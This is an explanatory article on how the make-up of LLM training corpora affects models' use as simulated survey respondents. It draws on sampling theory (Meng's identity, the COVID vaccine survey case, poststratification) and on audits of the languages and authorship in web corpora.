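# Representativeness of training corpora and the accuracy of language models as models of human opinion

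## Language models as predictors of public opinion

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train these models on a corpus, a body of text made up largely of web pages and books, and nobody chose its writers to represent any population. Since about 2023, pollsters, companies and social scientists have put survey questions to the models and treated the output as an estimate of how people would answer.

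Survey researchers normally justify statements about a whole country by drawing a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Training corpora are not sampled this way. How much this harms a language model's estimates of public opinion, if at all, depends on how opinions in the text affect the model's answers.

### How a text predictor comes to carry opinions

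In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) asked simulated Americans a question for the survey firm Verasight: "Would you support or oppose making Washington, DC its own state?" The options were support, oppose and not sure. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its members who choose each option. To use invented figures, the distribution among adults might be 45% support, 40% oppose and 15% not sure. A model's opinion distribution is the probability it gives to each option.

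In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model receives the beginning of a document and predicts the next piece. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more probable. This can teach the model about opinions on statehood for Washington, D.C., without any direct question on the subject. Suppose a forum post opens by complaining that Washington's residents pay federal taxes but have no vote in the Senate. Its writer probably favours statehood, and a model that has learned this pattern predicts the rest of the post better. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, argues more generally that a model has to simulate the people in a forum discussion, including their goals and dispositions, to continue it well.

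*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) showed in a small experiment that a language model can learn to distinguish types of author from unlabelled text. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believed the propositions in set A, another believed those in set B, and the third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without stating the author's type, and trained a small network to predict the text. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-author, 33% with a B-author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. By fixing the network's starting state, Andreas could make it write as an A-author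 89% of the time.

So the network had learned what each type of author believed and how common each type was, but it had no beliefs of its own. Andreas describes a language model as a smoothed version of the distribution of what people wrote, which may differ from the distribution of what people believe. His three types of author wrote equal amounts. If the A-authors had written two thirds of the encyclopedia, two thirds of the network's articles should have resembled theirs, regardless of what the rest of the toy world believed.

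Models can also learn about public opinion from reports of it, since the corpus contains these as well as people's own expressions of opinion. Morris and colleagues note that pollsters have published thousands of results on approval of President Trump, all available as training text. A model can repeat a published result without inferring it from forum posts, and if the pollster drew a good sample, the figure is good no matter who wrote the rest of the corpus. This may be one reason models do best on the questions that pollsters ask most often.

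A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Given the statehood question, it continues the text as a document might, perhaps with an answer and perhaps with another question. Developers then turn the model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example dialogues and human or automated ratings. The assistant may favour one answer more strongly than the base model did, or decline to take a side. Nearly everyone who simulates a survey with a commercial product uses a post-trained model, so the answers reflect post-training as well as the corpus.

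### Three tasks under one name

Researchers say that a model "predicts opinion" when it does any of three quite different things.

A language model may be given the statehood question without any information about who is answering. Its output is then its default opinion, a single distribution that cannot match both Democrats and Republicans if the two parties disagree. One can ask whose views this default opinion resembles, but it is not a forecast of anyone's views.

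A model may instead estimate how a population answers. The population can be a country or a group within it. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of the 2024 US presidential election, prompted models to predict voters' answers "by assigning percentages to each possible answer".

A language model can also answer as a particular person or group, under a persona prompt. Morris and colleagues simulated, among others, a Black man aged 45 to 64 in South Carolina who had at most a high-school education and an income under $25,000, called himself an independent and very liberal, and had not voted in 2024. A model that answers a survey this way is called a synthetic respondent, and a set of them is called a silicon sample. Combining their answers gives a bottom-up population estimate.

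Language models can be used to predict public opinion in several ways, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two of them using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers took 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and split the respondents into twenty groups by race, gender and ideology. For each of the 1,680 pairs of question and group, they asked the model once for the group's percentages and, separately, asked it twenty times to answer as a member of the group. The direct request came closer to the human distribution in 77.3% of cases. The in-character answers varied far too little, with a standard deviation that was on average 0.423 lower than the human one,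 while that of the directly requested percentages was 0.042 higher. Giving a group's simulated members more similar answers than its real members give is called flattening. For example, if 60% of a group supports a policy and the model picks the group's most likely answer every time, all twenty simulated members support it.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that a language model can describe a distribution in writing more accurately than it reproduces it in its output probabilities. When a model was told how biased a coin was and asked to simulate a flip, the probabilities it put on heads and tails did not match the stated bias, but when asked to write out the percentages, it got them about right. The difference was large on survey questions. GPT-4's written percentages for a group missed the human ones by 0.229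 on average, meaning that about 23% of the answers would have to move to another option to match. The probabilities it put on the answer options missed by 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal probability.

The same split appears in newer models. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three open models to predict national groups' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs in dozens of countries. On 37% of the questions, the option to which a model gave the largest written percentage was not the one it would choose when answering. Both methods were about equally good at finding a country's most popular answer, or one near it on the scale, so the advantage of written percentages was limited mostly to predicting the spread of answers.

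Silicon samples can also estimate overall opinion well while misrepresenting subgroups or the relationships between opinions. Morris and colleagues built 1,000 synthetic respondents from census records and had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model of March 2026, estimate how likely each was to give each answer. The national totals came within 2.1 percentage points of real polling on Trump approval and 1.8 points on voting for Congress, but were off by 8.8 points on DC statehood. Across all sixteen questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the country, 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The model put both parties too close to an even split, and errors in opposite directions cancelled in the national total. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found a similar pattern with the same model and 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey.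 The averages were moderately accurate, but the simulated respondents' answers varied too little, and the correlations between their opinions bore little resemblance to those among real people.

### What "representative" can mean

Representativeness is how closely a corpus or a model's answers match a specified population on a specified measure. Much confusion comes from not specifying the measure. A corpus may resemble what people in the population write or what they think. A pollster needs only the model's answers to resemble what they think.

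A complete record of what people have written can still misrepresent how their opinions are divided. Suppose that 45 of 100 adults support statehood, 40 oppose it and 15 are unsure, and that a corpus contains everything they have ever posted. If each supporter has written three posts about statehood, each opponent one and the unsure none, the corpus holds 135 posts in favour and 40 against. In that case, 77% of the posts on statehood support it, compared with 45% of the adults, and none come from the undecided.

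Suppose the corpus were corrected so that its posts divided 45, 40 and 15, as the population does. A model that learned those proportions exactly would still answer in favor of statehood 100 times out of 100 if it always output its most probable answer. Context also affects the answers. Andreas's network adjusted its predictions to the likely author of the text it was given, and a survey question in formal English resembles the text around some writers' posts more than others'. Post-training then changes the probabilities again. Therefore, neither a corpus that matches a population's writing nor one that matches its opinions guarantees that the model's answers will match those opinions.

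A model can also match a country's opinions well after training on almost none of its text. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and territories by how well their opinions matched the percentages that OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct wrote when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, level with the United States and other Western countries, although the training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute the score to the fact that Mongolian opinion on these questions is spread almost evenly over the options. A model that spreads its percentages widely will match such a country without any information about it. Liu and colleagues do not rule out real agreement, but either way, a good score for a country is poor evidence that the corpus covers its people well. By the same reasoning, the scores of Egypt and Myanmar, which ranked near the bottom, do not prove that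 the corpus neglected them.

### Who uses the predictions

Real surveys have become hard to run. Morris and colleagues estimate that between 0.5 and 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Simulated interviews are cheap by comparison. Lam and colleagues generated 60,360 of them, each covering 27 questions, for about $302. They also counted 75 preprints since January 2023 that actually build silicon samples (sets of simulated respondents), most of them modeled on the first such study, by Argyle and colleagues.

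*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar et al., 2026), by a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives the fullest account of current practice. It describes three uses of synthetic respondents. Researchers test draft questionnaires on them to catch ambiguous wording and broken question sequences before any human sees the questions. Researchers also use them to fill gaps in human data, for instance where a survey reached too few members of some group. Some vendors sell entirely synthetic "samples". The task force considers synthetic responses the riskiest of the core uses of AI in surveys, and entirely synthetic samples particularly risky. It prefers the term "synthetic responses" because no one has been sampled, and it leaves open whether the output counts as public opinion. Its advice on validation includes keeping some human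 respondents for comparison.

The task force's report notes that cheap simulation is most tempting when people are expensive to reach. The task force suspects that models simulate these people least accurately, a concern that bears directly on the make-up of corpora.

Companies already sell simulated opinion data despite this caution. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on Americans' trust in their doctors and nurses that came from Aaru, a New York start-up that polls simulated people. The New Statesman (2026) reported that the article did not at first label the figure as simulated. Aaru is valued at $1 billion, according to *AI polls are fake polls*, a piece in Nate Silver's newsletter. The same piece describes a poll by the Public Sentiment Institute that added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents, making the agents nearly a quarter of the total. The poll aggregator 50+1 (2026)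 has decided not to collect such polls. It also reports that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine human and synthetic panels, and that Simile, a start-up that predicts human behaviour, raised $100 million in February.

Gallup is more cautious. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, describe a partnership with Simile that builds agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's probability-based panel. Gallup wants to try the agents for pretesting questions, exploring new concepts and modelling hard-to-reach groups, but says it will not use them for its published population estimates. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that the usual recommendation in marketing research is also to limit silicon samples to generating ideas and pilot studies. For policy testing, Harvard's Ash Center describes populations of thousands of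 agents that a politician's office could question like a polling panel and that would answer follow-up questions immediately.

### The claim and its rivals

One claim is that the mix of languages and writers in a training corpus biases a model's predictions of public opinion towards the views of those who wrote most of the text. Peng and Yang (2025) give the most common version in *Recalibrating the Compass*, arguing that internet text favours the perspectives of English-speaking, educated and affluent people, so models simulate rural people and speakers of minority languages less accurately. If this is right, errors should lean towards the views of the over-represented writers and change when only the corpus changes; the existence of errors is not enough to prove the claim.

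Many things besides training data can cause errors in simulated surveys. Peng and Yang list seven sources of bias, of which training data is only one. Post-training is the most serious alternative explanation. *SimBench* (2025), a large benchmark of simulated behaviour, found that tuning a model to follow instructions improves its predictions where people largely agree and worsens them where people are divided. The order and labels of the options can also change a model's answers considerably, as can the choice between asking for percentages and asking for answers in character. A persona prompt can produce a stereotype. The model may also exaggerate the most common view in a group, as *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) documents within subgroups. Some errors concern events that happened after the model was trained. Morris and colleagues had their largest error, 12.8 points, on how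 much Americans had heard about one such event, a military strike in Venezuela. The same team attributed 3.6 of its 6.6 points of average error to faulty inputs, namely the political attitudes it had to guess for each simulated person before the language model answered anything. Finally, the human survey may be inaccurate, or the score may reward the wrong thing, as it perhaps did for Mongolia.

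## Sampling theory: why a larger corpus can still misjudge a population

A training corpus can be treated as a sample with no sampling design. It holds only the opinions of people who happened to write something that a developer later collected. Survey statisticians had already studied such samples in self-selected web surveys and administrative records. Their central result, from *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018), splits the error of any average into three factors, only one of which is the amount of data.

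### Meng's identity

In a population of N adults, let G be 1 for each adult who supports a proposed policy and 0 otherwise, so that the average of G is the share in favour. Let R be 1 for each adult whose opinion is in the data and 0 otherwise, so that the average of R is f, the share of the population included. For now, each included adult contributes one statement of opinion.

The share of support in the data is the number of included supporters divided by the number of included people. Dividing both numbers by N turns them into population averages, so the share equals the average of R × G divided by f. Subtracting the true share, the average of G, gives the error:

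error = [average of (R × G) − f × average of G] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation, ρ, times their two standard deviations. Since R is always 0 or 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1 − f)/f), and the result is Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. For a yes-or-no question, its maximum is 0.5, reached when the population is evenly split. Meng's data defect correlation, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the data and holding the opinion. The identity holds exactly for any dataset because its derivation uses only algebra and assumes nothing about how people came to be included.

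Suppose 2.5 million of 250 million adults have written about a policy on which the adults are evenly split. Then f is 0.01, the middle factor is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the text shows 52.5% support. A random sample of 400 people typically misses by 0.5/√400, which is also 2.5 points, so the text from 2.5 million writers is about as accurate as that sample.

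In this example, a correlation of 0.005 means that 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents wrote something, a difference of one person in a thousand. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for reporting a Trump vote in a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election. The economics blog post *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains that case in the same way, with Trump voters' probability of answering a pollster 0.001 lower than that of others.

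Mistakenly treating the 2.5 million writers as a random sample would give an estimate of 52.5% with a margin of error of about 0.06 points. The true figure, 50%, is almost 80 standard errors away. More data would narrow the interval around the wrong number, an effect Meng calls the big data paradox.

Random selection prevents this by keeping the correlation close to zero, typically around 1/√N, which is 0.00006 for 250 million adults. When people select themselves, nothing makes the correlation shrink as the population grows. In a town of 10,000, a self-selected 1% with a correlation of 0.005 would also miss by 2.5 points. Nobody would notice, because even 100 randomly chosen residents would typically miss by 5. The error matters in large populations, where people expect a big sample to be precise.

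More writers reduce the error only if the newcomers bring in the views that were missing, and more text from the same writers may not reduce it at all. If the number of writers rose to 25 million and the correlation stayed at 0.005, the error would fall to 0.75 points. But the correlation can easily rise too. If ten times as many people write and supporters remain just as over-represented, with 10.5% of supporters and 9.5% of opponents writing, the text still shows 52.5% support and the correlation rises to about 0.017.

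Corpora also contain far more text from some people than from others. The same algebra works with W, the amount each person has written, in place of R. The middle factor becomes the standard deviation of W divided by its average, which is large when a few people do most of the writing, and ρ becomes the correlation between W and holding the opinion. In the invented corpus on statehood for Washington, D.C., supporters wrote more on average than other adults, so the corpus was 77% in favour when 45% of adults were.

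Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because everyone in the data has R = 1. The calculation requires the true answer from another source, such as an election result. ρ is also specific to each question, so the same corpus may be nearly unbiased on one policy and badly biased on another. Meng's identity also requires that the recorded opinions can be trusted, which is a strong condition for text that includes jokes, advertising and posts written to provoke.

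### The vaccine surveys

The best-known test of the identity uses a factual question, because the true answer to an opinion question is seldom known. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published counts of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and three surveys asked people whether they had received one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the survey results with the CDC counts. The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University ran through Facebook, drew about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse drew about 75,000 per wave, and an online panel from Axios and Ipsos drew about 1,000.

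By mid-May the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, Household Pulse's was 14 and the small panel's was 4.2. The panel's 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the Facebook survey's were so narrow that they had practically no chance of containing it. Taking the CDC count as the truth, Bradley and colleagues solved the identity for ρ and calculated the size of the random sample that would have been equally accurate. For the Facebook survey in April, it was fewer than 10 people.

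All three surveys weighted their respondents to match the population more closely. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and even after weighting, only 21% of its respondents had no more than a high-school education, compared with 39% of adults. Less educated adults were less likely to have had the vaccine, which explains part of the error. Household Pulse weighted by education and race and matched the census closely on both, but its estimate was still 14 points too high. Either vaccinated people were more likely to respond than unvaccinated people of the same education and race, or some respondents gave wrong answers.

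Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of this analysis in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but object to ρ as a measure of a survey's quality.

ρ can change even when the survey does not. In their example, half the population is keen on vaccines and half is sceptical, and the keen half is four times as likely to respond. When 20% of the keen and 10% of the sceptical have been vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When those rates reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error has quadrupled and ρ has nearly tripled, although nobody's likelihood of responding has changed.

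They also point out that false answers affect ρ. In one of their examples, an interviewer visits a perfect random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. Solving the identity for ρ gives a large value, which suggests bad selection even though the selection was flawless. In their opposite case, only vaccinated people respond, half of them misread the question, and the errors cancel to give a ρ near zero for a terrible sample. This objection matters a great deal for language models because post-training that pushes an assistant towards one answer resembles the intimidating interviewer. Anyone who calculated ρ from the assistant's error would wrongly attribute the effect of post-training to the corpus.

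Their remaining objection is that the identity covers only one task, estimating a population average, while the survey was built to detect trends and compare places. Even on 27 March 2021, when the survey was close to its worst at ranking the states by vaccination rate, a random sample would have needed almost 4,000 people to rank them as well.

Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands*, examined the Facebook survey in India, where its estimates of the vaccination rate had a median error of 39 percentage points. A typical 25,000 responses estimated that rate only as accurately as a random sample of two people, but they estimated the change from one week to the next as accurately as a random sample of about 1,900. In the United States, the survey was equivalent to a random sample of about 2,000 people for estimating the gap between men and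 women, and seven for the overall rate. A biased source can therefore be useful for comparisons if its bias is similar for both of the things being compared. By analogy, a language model could be wrong about how many people support a policy and still be right about which groups support it more.

### Conditioning on who is speaking

Meng's identity describes an average over everyone in the data, but a language model that has learned what each group thinks can estimate the groups' opinions separately. Andreas's small network, for example, learned to write as three types of author from text that never named the types. A user can weight the group estimates by each group's share of the population, taken from a census. Statisticians call this poststratification, and simulated surveys that use persona prompts rely on the same idea.

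Suppose that half of a country's adults live in cities and half in the countryside, and that 70% of city adults and 40% of rural adults support a policy. True support is then 55%. Suppose also that city adults write 80% of the text in a corpus. If the writers in each group think like the rest of the group, support in the raw text is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40, or 64%. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40, or 55%. This correction would work even if city adults wrote 95% of the text, provided the model could still learn rural opinion from the remaining 5%.

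Now suppose that 55% of the rural people who write support the policy, while support among all rural adults is still 40%. The raw text now shows 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 55, or 67%. Reweighting gives 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 55, or 62.5%. This removes 4.5 points of the 12-point error. The remaining 7.5 points are the 15-point gap between rural writers and all rural adults, multiplied by the rural share of the population, 0.5. Census data can correct the size of the rural group, but they don't include the opinions of rural adults who don't write.

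The correction therefore assumes that, within each group, people who write think like people who do not. Smaller groups can make this more plausible. If rural writers differ from their neighbours only because more of them went to university, splitting the rural group by education solves the problem. But each split leaves less text to learn from in each group, and no split helps if the difference lies in something that nobody recorded, such as trust in institutions or how much people enjoy arguing.

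Human surveys show that the assumption can fail even after careful matching. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) examines the 2024 edition of the Cooperative Election Study, the survey programme that Gong and colleagues used as their human benchmark. Its organisers pick each of 60,000 respondents to resemble a randomly drawn American adult on traits such as gender and race, but Trump voters were still underrepresented. Counting only people confirmed to have voted, Chooi found a correlation of −0.0030, compared with the −0.0045 that Meng had reported for 2016. The programme's final weights remove most of this bias, but they rely on the election result.

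Chooi also subtracted the bias measured in 2016 from the raw 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This kind of correction requires a past case in which the true figure became known. Elections regularly provide one, but for most opinions the true figure is never known. The correction also works only as long as the same sorts of people stay silent.

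Reweighting a corpus is also difficult because web text rarely comes with details about its author. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, discusses when errors in the variable used for adjustment, such as misreported past votes, cancel the benefit of adjusting. A language model can make the same kind of error because it has to infer the author's group from the text. In the original example, if typical city residents wrote a quarter of the text that the model classifies as rural, its estimate of rural support rises from 40% to 47.5%, and the reweighted total rises from 55% to almost 59%. Such errors distort estimates for the smaller group most, because the larger group has much more text that can be misclassified.

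Published polls in the corpus can make a model accurate even when the within-group assumption fails. If a poll reports 40% support among rural people, for example, the model could give the right answer even if every rural post were unrepresentative. The assumption therefore matters most for questions and populations that pollsters have neglected.

### Total survey error, adapted to simulation

Selection is only one source of survey error, and survey researchers have long catalogued the others. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the textbook Bit by Bit, divides errors into representation (who the researcher talks to) and measurement (what the researcher learns from them). Representation errors come from people missing from the sampling list, chance variation in who is sampled, and people who do not respond. Measurement errors come from questions that capture the wrong thing,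 mistaken or untrue answers, and processing mistakes. Reinhart and Tibshirani recommend this framework over any single number, and Rothschild and colleagues use it to assess AI in surveys.

The sampling error that pollsters usually report can be a small part of a poll's total error. The blog post *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026) cites an analysis of US election polls from 1998 to 2014 in which the total error was about twice what the reported margins implied. The human surveys used to judge language models also have errors beyond sampling error.

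Sen, Ahnert and colleagues adapted the framework to language models in *Total simulated survey error* (2026). *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes the adapted version as following a simulation from start to finish and tracing errors to the design stage that produced them. Sen and colleagues applied it to a simulation of how Americans voted in 2024. Whether the persona included attitudes such as party identification and ideology affected accuracy more strongly and consistently than any other design choice. This fits the within-group assumption, since people who share a party and an ideology differ less in how they vote. It may also simply reflect that a person's party is almost enough to predict their vote.

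Errors in a simulated survey can come from who is simulated or from how the simulated people answer. A user can use census figures to correct the mix of simulated people. The corpus and post-training mainly affect how those people answer, which census figures can't correct.

### Tests on language models

The big data paradox has a close counterpart in simulated surveys. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used answers from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to American National Election Studies questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups. When the researchers treated these answers as real responses, intervals meant to contain the true average 85% of the time did so in only 3% of cases. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, found more generally that too many simulated responses produce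 intervals that are too narrow and often miss the truth, because each additional response reduces random noise but not the model's bias. They therefore limit the number of simulated responses. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the value of simulated answers as a number of human respondents, much as Bradley and colleagues did for the Facebook survey.

Under sampling theory, each synthetic respondent should also answer like a randomly chosen member of the group described in its persona prompt. Suchecki and Florès tested this by building 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from 31 recorded attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Those attributes explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% of the variation in answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73% in those from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The models were giving something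 close to a typical answer for each profile.

That need not be a problem for poststratification, which needs only each group's average, but the averages were also wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "quite interested" in politics for 80% of the personas and GPT-5-mini for 89%, while 33% of the real people gave that answer. Reweighting cannot remove an error that has the same direction in every group. Suchecki and Florès could not determine whether the error came from the corpus or from post-training.

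*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested reweighting. The researchers asked 640 personas to choose between two positions on each of a set of questions and compared their choices with a human survey. The personas were spread evenly across demographic groups, and reweighting them to match the survey's demographics barely changed the results. Most of the disagreement with the human survey must have come from how the personas answered. Reweighting also has little effect when a model gives different groups nearly the same answer.

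The within-group assumption is harder to test. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) compares reweighting with other corrections on datasets that pair human answers with simulated ones. These datasets do not record who declined to respond, so the researchers hid some of the human answers themselves, using one rule that satisfies the assumption and another that breaks it. Such an experiment can show how a correction behaves when the assumption fails, but not how often the assumption fails among people who write online. Measuring that requires a survey of both people who post and people who do not.

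Meng's identity is only an analogy when applied to a corpus. Calculating ρ would require knowing what every member of a population thinks and whether the corpus contains their writing, and web pages do not provide that information. Even if ρ were known, the identity would give the error of a simple count of opinions in the text, which may be far from the model's error. A researcher could get closer to estimating ρ by asking a probability sample of people for their opinions and for permission to look up their posts, then checking which posts a developer had used for training.

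## Audits of the corpora: which languages and whose writing they contain

Nobody has calculated the data defect correlation of a training corpus, but researchers can determine how much of the text is in each language, which sites it came from and, less reliably, who wrote it. They can repeat this analysis at successive stages of selection. People publish some of what they think, a crawler copies some of that, filters discard most of the copies, and the developer decides how heavily to use the rest.

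Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a US nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. It releases a new crawl about once a month, typically containing more than two billion pages. According to Common Crawl, a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not disclose what their corpora contain, so auditors study the crawl itself and the corpora released by other developers.

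### Languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' command of thirty languages, lists each language's number of speakers and its share of the pages in one crawl, CC-MAIN-2026-12 from March 2026. The last column below divides the share of pages by the number of speakers.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Share per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
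| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 1,100 | 4.99 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66 | 0.83 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 4.6 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| Polish | 40 | 2.04 | 5.1 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15 | 11.5 |

English has by far the most pages in Common Crawl, but several smaller languages have more pages per speaker. Czech has about four times as many pages per speaker as English and 65 times as many as Arabic. The English figure is low partly because the 1.5 billion English speakers include many people who learned it as a second language and may write little in it. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers and 5.6% of Common Crawl's pages, while Russian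 has 3.1% of the speakers and 6.5% of the pages.

A language's share of a corpus is a poor guide to how well the corpus covers a country. Burkert and colleagues note that English dominates the Philippine web, so a Filipino's opinions may well be in the corpus in English. But evidence on where English pages come from suggests that this improves coverage only a little. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) audited C4, an English corpus that Google built from the April 2019 crawl. In a sample of 175,000 pages, servers in the United States hosted 51.3%. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1%, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

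Those figures are probably too low, since a Nigerian business can rent a server in Virginia. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used better evidence of location, the pages on which website owners describe themselves, and assigned a country to 6.5 million English-language sites. India came third, after the United States and the United Kingdom. New Zealand, with about five million people, was in the top ten, but Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were not.

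Researchers also disagree about how much of the web is in English. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5% of websites use English. OBDILCI's *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026), from a group that studies languages online, puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites and attributes the higher figure to methods that mishandle multilingual sites. Common Crawl's statistics have a related weakness, since they count only the main language of each document even though the language detector can find up to three, according to Common Crawl's page on the dataset- and model-sharing site Hugging Face. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

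If English made up 22% of the web, its share of the crawl would be almost twice as large, and the crawler would be responsible for much of the imbalance. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content". Since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to send in addresses of sites to crawl.

Developers' choices raise the share of English further. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* reports that English makes up 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages, while English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the data on Hugging Face by volume and 79.4% of all downloads. The gap may be narrowing, since the English share of downloads was 67.6% in November 2025.

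FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora that Hugging Face filtered from Common Crawl's releases since 2013, show the same imbalance. FineWeb contains over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English. FineWeb-2 contains over three trillion words in total across the other languages it covers, so a developer who used both corpora in full would train mostly on English.

The language shares in FineWeb-2 resemble those of the crawl. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, states that 13.3% of FineWeb-2's documents are in Russian, 12.7% in Mandarin, 9.4% in German and 1.3% in Standard Arabic. For twenty large languages, including Russian, the Apertus developers kept only the top tenth or third of documents by quality score. They sampled the other languages, including Korean, at random, so documents in those languages did not have to pass this test of style or content.

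### Who writes and who stays silent

Most members of online communities read without posting. This skews the opinions in a corpus of posts if people's views affect whether they post, as the theory of the spiral of silence predicts. According to the theory, people keep quiet when they believe most of the group disagrees with them, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more of them.

In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) tested whether people are more likely to post opinions they think most of their community shares. They surveyed 58 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, from twelve political discussion communities on Reddit. On topics such as abortion and affirmative action, participants chose the statement they agreed with, estimated whether most of the community agreed too, and rated how likely they were to post it. Across 439 responses,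 participants reported a high likelihood of posting 47.2% of the time when they felt they were in the majority and 27.9% of the time when they did not.

The paper's headline figure, that people who see themselves in the minority remain silent 72.1% of the time, counts everyone who did not say they would post, including people who were undecided. The sample is small, and all the answers concern an imagined discussion. But the gap between people who see themselves in the minority and those who see themselves in the majority is large. On affirmative action, people were about four times as likely to share a view they thought popular as one they thought unpopular.

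Zhao and colleagues also compared what people share on r/politics, a very large community for US political news, with what its members believe. Liberal outlets accounted for 74.4% of the links, while 58.6% of the active members they surveyed called themselves liberal. The 16-point gap only roughly measures how much liberal opinion is overrepresented, because sharing an article from a liberal newspaper is not quite the same as stating a liberal opinion. In a conservative community, liberal opinion would presumably be underrepresented instead. These distortions would cancel out in a corpus only if it held similar amounts of text from both kinds of community.

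Reddit's users have also influenced corpora through their votes. For GPT-2 (2019), OpenAI collected the web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 71% of Reddit's users were male, 59% were aged 18 to 29, and 43% were liberal compared with 19% conservative. Zhao's participants were less willing to post or upvote opinions they thought unpopular, so selecting pages by votes could make such opinions even rarer in a corpus.

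The votes selected articles, however, and professionals wrote many of them. Gururangan and colleagues examined an open copy of the GPT-2 corpus and found that 1% of its sites supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each. American newsrooms are also unrepresentative of the American public. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the population but 17% of newsroom staff.

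Wikipedia is also a standard part of training corpora. Most of its editors are men, few are from rural areas, and a small number of them write most of the text. Because articles are supposed to be neutral, the editors' opinions may have more effect on which topics Wikipedia covers than on what it says about a policy.

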